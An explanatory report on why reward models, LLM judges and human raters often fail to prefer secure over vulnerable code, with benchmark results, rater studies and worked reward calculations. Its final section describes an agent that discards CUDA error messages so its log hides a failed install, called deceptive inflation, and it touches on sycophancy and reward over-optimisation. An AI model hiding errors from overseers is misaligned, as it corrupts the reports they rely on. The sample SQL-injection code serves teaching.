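# Why reward models miss insecure code and other hidden technical harms

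## How ratings become a reward, and when a harm is hidden from the rater

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this stage it is a poor assistant, because it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training, using human preferences as one of the main signals. A person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Raters cannot read every answer the model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on a large collection of the raters' choices. The reward model scores any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

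Using ratings as a reward works as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they miss some harms. A program can do everything the user asked and still let a stranger read the customer database, and a treatment plan can read well and still contain an unsafe step. In this report, a hidden technical harm is one that people can recognise only with specialist knowledge or a specialist check. Insecure code is the most convenient example because researchers can establish whether a flaw is there without asking people which answer they prefer.

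### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the language model on good examples of questions and answers so that it follows instructions. Second, they sample several answers to each of many requests, have raters compare them, and train the reward model on the comparisons. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answers new requests. The reward model scores those answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

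*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early, small-scale example of this method applied to language. The researchers had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on their choices, and then trained the policy against that reward model. They could repeat the process with summaries from the improved policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams do keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. A mistake in the labels can therefore be corrected, but someone has to notice it first.

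The reward approximates the rater's judgement, which itself only approximates how good an answer is. Lambert calls the reward a proxy at best and warns of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score even though the score no longer tracks quality. Developers usually guard against this with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model.

The recipe has several variants. Developers can replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. Judges are cheap to run at scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists their biases as the main issue with these labels. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request with the better one labeled. In best-of-n selection, the developer uses the reward only to choose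 among finished answers, leaving the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

Unlike most writing, code can be run, so its reward can come from tests instead of a rater's opinion. In *Themis*, a study of reward models for code, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) report that post-training for code generation has largely avoided reward models and used test results instead. They object that this limits training to whether self-contained, runnable code does its job, and leaves out qualities such as security.

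### What the number means

Raters supply choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by e^a gives the second. Suppose A scores one point more than B. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

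To fit the reward model, the developer works backwards from the raters' choices to the rewards. The developer starts with an ordinary language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number, the reward, after the model has processed the request and the answer. For each preference pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the current rewards assign to the rater's choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, which training tries to reduce. If the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss is about 0.31. If it is one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and the procedure makes a larger correction.

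The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward, and is not a grade for safety or anything else.

The label also records only which answer the rater chose, not why. One rater may choose an answer for its clear layout and another because the alternative was dangerous, but the reward model receives the same label from both. If a rater never noticed a flaw, their choice carries no information about it.

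### Two functions that pass the same test

Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the policy returns these two candidates.

```python
def find_user_a(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_user_b(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
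```

Both send a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A rater who tries the name Smith gets the same rows from each and has no obvious reason to prefer either.

The functions differ in how they pass the name to the database. The first inserts the visitor's text into the command, so the database receives a single string in which only quotation marks separate the programmer's instruction from the visitor's input. A visitor called O'Reilly breaks the command by accident, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and leaves a fragment that the database cannot interpret. A hostile visitor can close the quotation on purpose and add SQL, such as a condition that is true of every row, which makes the function return the whole table. The second function sends the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately, as a parameter, so the database treats whatever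 arrives there as a name, apostrophes included.

The first function contains a vulnerability, a flaw in code that lets someone make the program do what its owner did not intend. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, count a design flaw or coding bug as a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to harm the people with a stake in the application. Ordinary use reveals little about such flaws because nobody in an ordinary test is trying to do harm.

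Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, which gives researchers a shared label for the same mistake in different programs. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue's entry on the flaw, rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and cites a 2008 case in which a single attack string compromised many web servers running different programs. The consequences it lists include reading and altering data, and logging in as another user without the password.

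Instead of looking for such flaws by eye, a rater can use a static analyser, a tool that checks code for vulnerabilities without running it. To catch SQL injection, it can trace text from the point where a visitor supplies it to the point where the program puts it into a query. MITRE warns that an analyser may raise a false alarm because it does not detect that the program has already made the input safe, and may miss a real flaw when the query passes through a custom function or an outside library. Paul and colleagues add that analysers mostly match predefined surface patterns, so they can miss flaws that depend on how a program behaves when it runs. An analyser's results are therefore fallible evidence, but they do not depend on how persuasive or tidy the answer looks.

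### Three kinds of hidden harm

A single test with the name O'Reilly would have exposed the flaw in the first function. How well a harm is hidden depends on who checks and what they try, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

Sometimes the rater could find the flaw with more time or a reason to look. Braz and colleagues asked 146 developers to review a change to a Java program, without mentioning security. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability, and 52 found it. The researchers then told the other 28 that the code had a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let them look again. Thirteen then found it, so they already had the knowledge, and they mostly explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security.

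The second look came with a hint, so this experiment doesn't show how much extra time alone would have helped. A later experiment tested the effect of instructions alone. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers different instructions for a single review of code with two planted flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive data, and password protection that used MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers with no special instructions, one found the leaking message (3%) and seven found the weak algorithm (21%). Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 19 found the message (46%) and 25 found the algorithm (61%). One sentence of instruction made a very large difference, so a rater who doesn't mention security hasn't necessarily judged the code to be safe.

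The extra time raters need also costs money. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had developers compare pairs of programs. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, and about nine when judging security or efficiency. With three developers per pair, the researchers estimated the cost at about $6 a pair, even at California's minimum wage.

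In other cases the rater lacks the knowledge to spot the problem, and looking at the code for longer does not help. Fifteen of the 80 reviewers in the 2021 experiment never found the SQL injection, even after the warning, and the reason they gave most often was lack of knowledge or experience. One had not known that such a thing was a vulnerability. The 2022 experiment shows this more clearly. Among reviewers without security instructions, those who missed the leaking error message mostly said that they had been concentrating on other things or had overlooked the line, while those who missed the weak algorithm, MD5, most often said that they did not know enough. The name MD5 is visible in the code, but a reviewer has to know that the algorithm is broken to recognize the problem. Braz and colleagues also gave some reviewers a security checklist, in one version limited to items relevant to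 the change, but it did not work significantly better than simply telling reviewers to look for security problems.

The reviewers gave these explanations after the researchers had shown them the answer, and they may have found it easier to write "I wasn't paying attention" than "I didn't know". The same SQL injection was a matter of attention for some reviewers and of knowledge for others, so whether a flaw belongs to one kind or the other depends on who the raters are. Liu and colleagues found a related difference between correctness and security. Notes from their developers suggest that they could check correctness by trying the code out, but that security was hard to assess without specialist knowledge.

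Dual-use content, meaning accurate technical information that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, is different because nothing in the answer is wrong. The CWE entry on SQL injection is a mild example. It shows the text an attacker would type and explains what the database does with it, so that programmers can understand and fix the flaw, but an attacker can read it too. Even a rater who was a security expert with unlimited time would find no error to mark down, and might well prefer the more complete explanation.

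For the two lookup functions, an expert can point to a safer answer that does the same job. A dual-use answer has no such corrected version, because removing the dangerous part also removes what the legitimate reader wanted. The harm depends on who is asking and what they could do with the information, which a comparison of two texts may not reveal. These factors can matter much more in fields such as chemistry than they do for the lookup functions.

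A reward model might score the vulnerable lookup function as highly as the safe one for three reasons, each with a different fix. The raters may not have seen the harm, in which case the reward model needs labels from better-informed raters. The reward model may have been able to detect the flaw but was never trained or asked to score security, in which case developers would need to change the training data and the scoring criterion. Or preference ratings may be unsuitable for this kind of harm, in which case developers should use static analysers and security tests instead.

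## What tests find when reward models, judges and developers compare secure and vulnerable code

Each of these explanations assumes that raters, judges and reward models fail to favour secure code, and researchers can test that assumption. They collect pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a known vulnerability and one without, and count how often the rater, judge or model prefers the secure one. This share is the security accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%. Published figures range from under 15% to over 99%. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers built their pairs, what they told the judge to look for and how they counted ties.

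### How CodePrefBench built its pairs

Liu and colleagues released the CodePrefBench test in 2024. The language models they tried are old now, but the results are still useful because developers and LLM judges compared the same programs. Of the test's 1,364 pairs, 207 contain a secure program and a vulnerable one. In another 660 only one program is correct, in 352 one runs faster, and in 145 the only standard is which program developers preferred.

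The vulnerable programs came from CyberSecEval, an earlier collection that includes 351 pieces of Python code in which security analysers had found a flaw. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, repair each piece, then ran the analysers again to check that the flaw was gone. They ended up with 207 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.

CyberSecEval's original requests also had to be replaced, because they described the insecure code and so gave the wrong answer an advantage. One of them asked for a "SHA1 hash". SHA-1 is an old algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of data, much weaker than its successor SHA-256. Given that request, the judge DeepSeek V2.5 chose the program that used SHA-1, which matched the wording. GPT-4o therefore wrote a more general request for each pair that either program could answer. Real users sometimes ask for the insecure option by name, so the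 new requests make the test fairer but also a little easier than ordinary use.

Finally, the researchers shuffled the order of the programs and deleted the comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers.

### Developers mostly saw no difference

Liu and colleagues asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of code samples. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority view counted as their answer. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced. They scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security.

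A score of 59.7% sounds like a group of people guessing, with a slight lean towards the right answer, but that isn't what happened. The developers could call two programs equal, and they did so for 73.9% of the security pairs. Each of those ties earned half a point:

score = share right + ½ × share called equal

59.7% = share right + ½ × 73.9%

The developers were therefore right on 59.7 − 37.0, or 22.7%, of the pairs and wrong on the 3.4% left after excluding those they called equal. Of the 207 pairs, they got 47 right, called 153 equal and got 7 wrong. When they picked a side, they chose the secure code 87% of the time.

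The paper prints half the tied share beside each score, so the same sum works for the other two criteria.

| Developers' verdicts | Right | Called equal | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers often had an opinion about efficiency and were wrong about a fifth of the time, but they seldom had an opinion about security. Majority voting may exaggerate this somewhat, because two developers who miss the flaw outvote one who spots it. Some of the 153 ties could be such cases.

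The developers' confidence ratings did not indicate the problem. They reported "high" confidence in 80.8% of their security verdicts and "very high" confidence in the other 19.2%, a larger "very high" share than for efficiency. Filtering out low-confidence ratings would have removed none of these verdicts.

All three developers chose the vulnerable program in one of the few pairs they got wrong. Both programs look up a running process by its number. The vulnerable one uses Python's `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands. Anyone who controls the input can replace the number with their own command, such as one that deletes files. The secure program uses `subprocess.run`, which starts the lookup tool directly and treats the input as plain text. The vulnerable program has the same flaw as the customer lookup function,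 but with a shell instead of a database. Again, the two programs behave identically for anyone who types a real process number.

### Judges told to look for security did much better

Liu and colleagues gave each LLM judge the request, both programs and a criterion for comparing them. The judge wrote brief feedback and then named the better program. On the security pairs, with security as the criterion, Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 99.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1%.

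These same judges were worse than the developers at correctness, where the best judge reached only 68.9%. Judging correctness requires working out what a program will do, and the judges often got this wrong, sometimes reporting errors in correct code. Many of the security flaws take much less working out. Liu and colleagues mention `exec` and `eval`, two Python functions that run any text as code. To catch these, a judge needs to recognize the function's name and identify why it is dangerous. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about unsafe functions and algorithms, and these generalist developers may have lacked that knowledge.

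Google's models were the exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.3%, but its score also hides a large number of ties, because Liu and colleagues gave half a point whenever a judge named no winner. Gemini picked the secure program in 44.0% of pairs, the vulnerable one in 1.4%, and neither in 54.6%, although the instructions called for a verdict. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 52.7% with no wrong choices at all, since it failed to decide in about 95% of pairs. (The paper's text puts the largest tied share at 47.3%, but that is the halved figure from its table.)

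Liu and colleagues describe the developers' ties as pairs marked equally secure, whereas Gemini's ties tended to come from finding fault with both programs. For the process lookup, Gemini wrongly concluded that `subprocess.run` was open to the same attack as `os.popen`. For a pair in which one program used SHA-1 and the other SHA-256, it raised a theoretical timing attack and never mentioned that SHA-1 is the weaker algorithm. The researchers suggest that Google may have trained the model to be cautious about security questions. Rating both programs as insecure is no more useful for training than rating both as secure, because neither result shows which program to prefer.

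### Taking away the criterion and putting back the comments

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed what a judge reads. The judges were small comparison models they had trained, one built on Mistral Nemo and one on Mistral 7B.

In one experiment, leaving the criterion blank hurt the models' ability to pick secure code much more than their ability to pick correct code. Security accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for the Nemo model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the 7B model. Correctness accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.8% for Nemo and fell from 59.5% to 55.0% for the 7B model. Replacing the specific criterion with a general one had little effect on security accuracy, which was 92.3% for Nemo and 91.8% for the 7B model.

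The models had always seen a criterion during training, so a blank one was unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop. Both still chose the safer program well over 50% of the time, so security continued to influence their choices without a prompt to consider it, though less than before.

In the other experiment, the researchers put the comments back and tested models that had been trained without them. Correctness accuracy dropped by about four points for the Nemo model and six for the 7B model, which fits the researchers' suspicion that a confident comment can make faulty code look sound. Security accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction.

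Training on commented code lowered the smaller 7B model's security accuracy from 91.8% to 79.2%, while the Nemo model's stayed close to 95%. Removing the comments from the test programs barely helped the 7B model (80.2%), so the damage seems to have happened during training, perhaps because the comments were easier to learn from than the code. This result comes from one model and one training run, so it may not hold generally.

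### Reward models on a larger and more varied test

Each of these models saw both programs at once, unlike a conventional reward model. Paul and colleagues tested dozens of conventional reward models on Themis-CodeRewardBench, a set of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages, published in May 2026. The pairs fall under five criteria, and roughly a thousand concern security. A reward model gets a pair right when it gives the better program the higher score.

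More than three-quarters of the security pairs come from commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. Paul and colleagues searched public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for changes to a single file that fixed a security problem. They kept only changes that the project had accepted and not later reversed. Several language models then rated each change, and the researchers kept those that the models agreed were real and specific security improvements. Each pair consists of the vulnerable program before the change and the secure one after it. The commits had no accompanying request, so a language model wrote one that either version could answer.

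Another 173 pairs are original to CodePrefBench. The rest come from small collections: 27 pairs of programs written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which an analyser had found flaws; 14 pairs from sets of published security fixes; and 8 Java fixes that people and tests had confirmed.

The table gives results for five existing reward models, rounded to whole percentages. Athene, Nemotron and Skywork are general-purpose models, AceMath is for mathematics, and AceCodeRM is for code.

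| Reward model | Correctness, all pairs | Security, all pairs | Correctness, commits only | Security, commits only | Security, CodePrefBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 88% | 78% | 80% | 77% | 81% |
| Nemotron-70B | 89% | 73% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 87% | 75% | 77% | 76% | 66% |
| AceMath-72B | 85% | 56% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 50% | 43% | 48% | 52% |

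The security results are better than Paul and colleagues suggest when they conclude that current reward models are largely unusable for criteria such as efficiency and security, "often degenerating to purely random scoring". On a thousand pairs, a model that guessed would score between 47% and 53% about 19 times in 20. Three of the conventional reward models, including AceCodeRM-32B, fall in that range, and AceMath-72B is just above it. But twelve existing models score above 70%, led by Athene-70B at 78%, so they clearly respond to something that goes with security. Even the best still favours the vulnerable program in more than a fifth of cases, which makes it a poor guide for training.

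On commits from real projects, these reward models are about as likely to miss an ordinary bug as a security flaw. When only commits are counted, Nemotron-70B scores 76% on correctness and 75% on security. The other four models also score about the same on both, and AceCodeRM-32B does slightly better on security. The first two columns show a larger gap, 89% against 73% for Nemotron-70B, because most of the correctness pairs come from programming exercises and contests, where reward models do very well, while most of the security pairs come from commits.

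Short, self-contained programs give the opposite result, with the reward model recognizing bugs far more reliably than vulnerabilities. One of the correctness collections consists of simple exercises into which people inserted bugs by hand, and Nemotron-70B ranks 99% of those pairs correctly. On CodePrefBench's security pairs, which are also short and have one clear flaw each, it ranks 60% correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

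A possible reason is that a commit gives a reward model other differences to judge by. Paul and colleagues note that improvements in qualities such as security often coincide with changes to what the code does. A security fix may also add a check or handle an error better, and a reward model could prefer the newer version for those changes without detecting the vulnerability. GPT-4o's repairs, which often swap one function or algorithm for another, offer fewer such clues. If this explanation is right, the commit scores overstate how well reward models detect the flaws themselves, but nobody has tested it on these pairs.

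### Why some scores are far below guessing

Some models in the same test scored far below chance on security. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model, scored 14.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter version of R3 scored about 30%. Taken literally, LMUnit's score means it can tell secure code from vulnerable code very well but consistently picks the vulnerable code.

Ties are a more likely explanation. These generative models write out an assessment and a score instead of computing a finely graded number, and Paul and colleagues blame the coarseness of such scores. If a model grades each program separately from 1 to 5, two programs that differ in one line will often both get a 4. A strict count treats that tie as a miss because the secure program didn't score higher. Suppose a model ties on 70% of pairs and guesses on the other 30%. It scores 15% under a strict count and 50% with half points for ties.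 LMUnit also scores only 39% on correctness, which fits a model that often ties, whatever the criterion.

How a test counts ties can therefore affect the score more than the choice of judge does. If ties had earned no credit, the developers who compared code for CodePrefBench would have scored 23% on security instead of 59.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored 44% instead of 71.3%. A low score from a generative model is still a problem for anyone who wants to train on its output, because a tie rewards the secure and vulnerable answers equally. But a low score isn't evidence that the model rates vulnerable code higher.

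### Real vulnerabilities with a forced choice

*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) avoided ties by having each judge answer with a single letter, A or B. Its pairs came from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in specific software. An existing dataset, MegaVul, links CVE entries to the code before and after the fix. In one example, a flaw in the networking program MiniUPnP let an attacker crash it. The judge sees both versions of the affected function but no coding request, and it picks one without being able to explain its choice.

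The researchers tested 14 language models on 500 functions in C or C++ and 500 in Java. In half of the test, the models say which version of the code they prefer, without any mention of security. GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored highest on C and C++, between 86% and 88%. Mistral Large 2512 scored lowest, at 48%, which is no better than guessing. The average was 75.6% for C and C++ and 74.0% for Java.

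In the other half, the instructions tell the model to pick the more secure version. This instruction raised average accuracy by only two points for C and C++ and three for Java. Thirteen of the 14 models improved, several by less than one point. The exception was Codestral 2508, whose accuracy fell by about seven points in both sets. Damie and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with this model, which was built mainly for writing code, but they didn't test this.

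They present choosing between two versions as a simpler substitute for writing code, which is what most people use these models for. For an LLM judge in post-training, though, choosing between two versions is the job. The judges that scored close to chance would be of little use there, and the best ones would still mislabel about one pair in eight.

The scores may be too high or too low. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen the repaired function in training and prefer it because it is familiar, which would raise its score. Commits that fix a vulnerability also sometimes change functions that were never vulnerable. If the pairs include any of these functions, no judge could reliably get them right, and every score is a little too low.

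### Why the results differ

The tests used different code pairs, instructions and kinds of model, so their scores are hard to compare. A few cases overlap enough to separate the causes.

When told to judge security, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1% on CodePrefBench's pairs, but on TOSSS's real vulnerabilities it scored 79.8% in C and C++ and 83.0% in Java. Llama 3 70B's scores fell further, from 96.6% to 72.1% in C and C++ and 77.3% in Java. Much of the gap is probably due to the difficulty of the pairs. Many of CodePrefBench's flaws consist of a function or algorithm known to be risky, and the repair replaces it with a safer one. A real vulnerability may be one missing check in a long function, with no suspicious name to reveal it. The benchmarks also cover different programming languages, and TOSSS's one-letter answers left the models no room to reason in writing, which may have lowered their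 scores.

Reward models do badly even on easy pairs, so harder pairs cannot explain their poor results. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, used as a judge with security as its criterion, scored 97.8% on CodePrefBench's 207 pairs. A reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same language model scored 71.7% on the 173 of those pairs that Paul and colleagues reused. The judge made so few errors that the 34 missing pairs cannot account for the difference. The language model could therefore already recognize most of these flaws before it was turned into a reward model.

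Several conditions differed between the two results. The judge was instructed to look for security, received both programs together, and could write out its reasoning before choosing. A conventional reward model has none of these advantages, and its score must cover overall quality, of which security is only one part. Training on preference pairs may also have changed what affects its score.

Researchers have isolated one of these differences, whether the criterion is stated, and two tests gave different results about how much it matters. Removing the criterion lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' models by 13 and 18 points, while adding it in TOSSS raised scores by two or three. The tests' designs may explain the gap. The two versions in a TOSSS pair are often nearly identical, and the judge has no request to consider, so it has little besides the fix to base a preference on. Telling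 it to consider security therefore adds little. In CodePrefBench, the judge also has a request to consider, and other differences between the programs can influence its choice. Two answers sampled during post-training usually differ in many more ways, including length, structure and explanation, so leaving the criterion unstated could matter more there than in either test.

Stating the criterion isn't always enough, either. Paul and colleagues mark a minority of the existing models they tested as able to follow a stated criterion. One of these, an Nvidia model with 32 billion parameters, got 77% on CodePrefBench's pairs but only 60% on security commits, worse than Athene or Skywork. The others include LMUnit and R3, whose ties make them hard to assess. The reward models that Paul and colleagues trained themselves, partly on security pairs, scored at least 87% on security at every size, so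 a reward model can learn something from the pairs.

### The flaws that never enter the test

Researchers building a test of this kind need to know which program in each pair is vulnerable, and every method of finding out favours certain flaws. CodePrefBench included a vulnerability only if an analyser detected it and GPT-4o could produce a version that passed the analyser's checks, so it left out flaws that analysers miss and would have left out any that GPT-4o couldn't repair. The label "secure" means only that the analyser no longer detects the original problem, and the repaired program may have others.

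The commits in Themis-CodeRewardBench went through a different filter. Paul and colleagues searched for changes that matched terms such as "cve", "command injection" and "hardcoded password", so they were less likely to find a fix that its author had described vaguely. The language models that then voted on the changes read the programmer's description along with both versions of the code, which makes a flaw easier to recognize than it would be for a judge without that description. Even so, a subtle fix was left out of the benchmark if these models failed to see what it had achieved. The benchmark therefore tests reward models on flaws that other language models have already recognized.

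Both filters remove the cases that matter most for hidden technical harms. For example, a web page might show a customer's invoice without checking that the visitor is that customer. The code uses no function known to be unsafe, and it does what it appears to do. To see the problem, a reader has to know that invoices are private and that no other part of the program makes the check. An analyser that matches known patterns would probably miss the flaw, and so might a language model shown only one file. Paul and colleagues used only changes to a single file, and Liu and colleagues list their reliance on short, self-contained programs as a limitation. Scores from either test are therefore likely to overstate how well judges and reward models recognise insecure code.

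TOSSS avoids both filters because people found and reported its vulnerabilities in working software. Damie and colleagues chose this source partly because tests that depend on analysers cover only what the analysers support. Language models from 2026 score lower on these pairs than models from 2024 did on CodePrefBench, as one would expect if the filters had removed the harder flaws. But each TOSSS pair still shows a single function next to its repaired version. During post-training, nobody supplies the repaired version, and both answers a judge compares may have the same flaw.

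## The view that reward models inherit what raters cannot see

On one view, a reward model that scores vulnerable code highly is working as designed. If raters overlook a flaw, a model that accurately predicts their choices will not penalize it either, and a larger model or a longer training run only makes those predictions more accurate. The failure would then be inherent in learning from preferences, whoever builds the reward model.

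### How often raters notice a flaw sets its penalty

A short calculation shows when this happens. Take two answers that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. Suppose a rater notices the flaw with probability q, and anyone who notices it picks the secure answer. A rater who misses it decides on other grounds, such as length or layout, and picks the secure answer with probability p. The secure answer then wins with probability

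P = q + (1 − q)p

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the lead in reward that fits these choices:

lead of the secure answer = log(P / (1 − P))

The developers who compared code for CodePrefBench took a side on about 26% of the security pairs, so 0.26 is a reasonable value of q for an illustration. If the two answers are otherwise equally attractive, p is 0.5, P is 0.63 and the secure answer leads by 0.53. But a secure answer often looks a little worse to a rater who doesn't know the purpose of the fix. Many fixes add a check or an extra error message, which such a rater may see as clutter. With p = 0.4, P is 0.556 and the lead shrinks to 0.22. With p = 0.3, P is 0.482 and the lead is −0.07, so the vulnerable answer gets the higher reward even though every rater who saw the flaw voted against it. The lead becomes negative when p falls below about 0.32.

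The ranking therefore reverses only if raters miss the flaw and the secure answer is also less attractive in ways they do see. Raters who notice the flaw still narrow the gap. With p = 0.3, the secure answer would trail by 0.85 instead of 0.07 if nobody noticed. The reward includes a penalty for the flaw, but its size depends on how many raters notice the flaw, not on how much damage it could do. If raters overlook two flaws equally often, one that exposes every customer's records lowers an answer's reward no more than one that exposes a version number.

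The code-review experiments by Braz and colleagues provide some measured values of q. Besides the SQL injection, their 2021 study tested a less familiar flaw on 66 other developers. A program for managing employees' holidays accepted a number without checking its limits, so an employee could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting user input, but the second has no textbook attack for reviewers to recall. Only 14 reviewers found it at first, and seven of the other 52 found it after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability.

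The table puts the detection rates from this study and the 2022 one into the formula.

| Flaw | Reviewers told to look for security? | Noticed (q) | Lead of the secure answer if p = 0.4 | Vulnerable answer wins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking error message | No | 3% | −0.33 | 0.48 |
| Unchecked number | No | 21% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| MD5 for passwords | No | 21% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SQL injection | No | 65% | 1.32 | never |
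| Leaking error message | Yes | 46% | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| MD5 for passwords | Yes | 61% | 1.19 | never |

The leaking error message is the clearest case for the view. Without instructions, almost any visible disadvantage in the secure answer would make the vulnerable one win. Adding instructions raises the secure answer's lead from −0.33 to 0.74.

These reviewers examined one change to a program. Raters comparing two answers might do better, since the difference between the answers could draw attention to the flaw. Raters might also do worse, because they might have less time and not expect to find defects. None of these experiments measured p, so the calculation shows how preference learning can reward a vulnerability, but not how often it does so in practice.

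### Why more labels from the same raters do not help

Collecting more labels reduces random error. Independent mistakes, such as misreading a request or clicking the wrong button, roughly cancel over thousands of labels if they are centred on the right answer. But when most raters miss a flaw for the same reason, their labels shift in one direction, and more data does not remove that shift, even if each rater works alone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this distinction while discussing whether stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their hypothesis about stress, but the statistical argument holds whatever causes the shift.

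In the example with P = 0.482, the secure answer would still win a majority in a batch of 100 labels about a third of the time, by luck. It would almost never do so in a batch of 10,000, so the extra labels make the wrong ranking more certain. Having three raters vote on each pair lowers the secure answer's win rate slightly, to 47.3%, because majority voting pushes any rate further from one half.

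Raters can make many of the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the ratings for each sentence, between five and six on average, raised this only to 80.6%. If the errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled most of their raters, and adding more raters of the same kind would not have corrected those errors.

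*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect the raters' shared error from the votes alone and subtract it. In the paper's model, each rater judges an answer by its true reward plus a personal bias towards some attribute, such as length. If the true reward of every answer with that attribute rose by one point and every rater's bias fell by one point, the totals would not change, so the probability of every vote would stay the same. A developer can therefore learn from the votes how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how much bias they all share.

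Preference data on security is similarly ambiguous. If raters choose the secure answer 48.2% of the time, they may notice the flaw about a quarter of the time and otherwise lean towards the vulnerable version, or they may never notice it and be nearly indifferent between the two. The reward model receives the same data in both cases.

Ferrara and colleagues removed much of the bias in experiments. They added signatures to answers, with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated raters who favoured some names. After ordinary training directly on the preference pairs, a policy that had started out balanced had a 96% probability of using the favoured kind of name. Their method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. It also removed about half of the bias that came from real raters' preference for longer answers. But the developer must name the attribute, detect it in each answer,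 and decide how often the trained policy should show it. To use the method on a vulnerability, the developer would therefore need a way to detect the flaw, which the raters lacked.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a compatible result for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user believes. It analyses the best reward that a population's preferences could produce, ignoring noise from small samples and the limits of the reward model. Even then, a single measure of the population's bias determines whether the reward favours agreement.

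### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far a rater either notices a flaw or doesn't. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a rater who is uncertain and knows it. An AI agent does something, such as installing software on a computer, and the rater sees only a log. From the log the rater forms a belief, a set of probabilities over what may have happened, and values the log at the average worth of those possibilities:

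apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | log of s) × G(s′)

Here s is what actually happened, the sum runs over every possible course of events s′, B is the rater's belief after reading the log, and G is the true value. The rater compares logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns the apparent value, and training then pushes the policy to raise it.

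In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, the company's programming software. The CUDA installation may fail, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards any error messages, so that after a failure the log contains nothing about CUDA. If the rater assumes this means the agent didn't try to install CUDA, they prefer that log to one with an error, and training favours discarding the messages. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that, compared with the best policy, the trained one makes the rater overestimate its results more and gets a higher score from the rater. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

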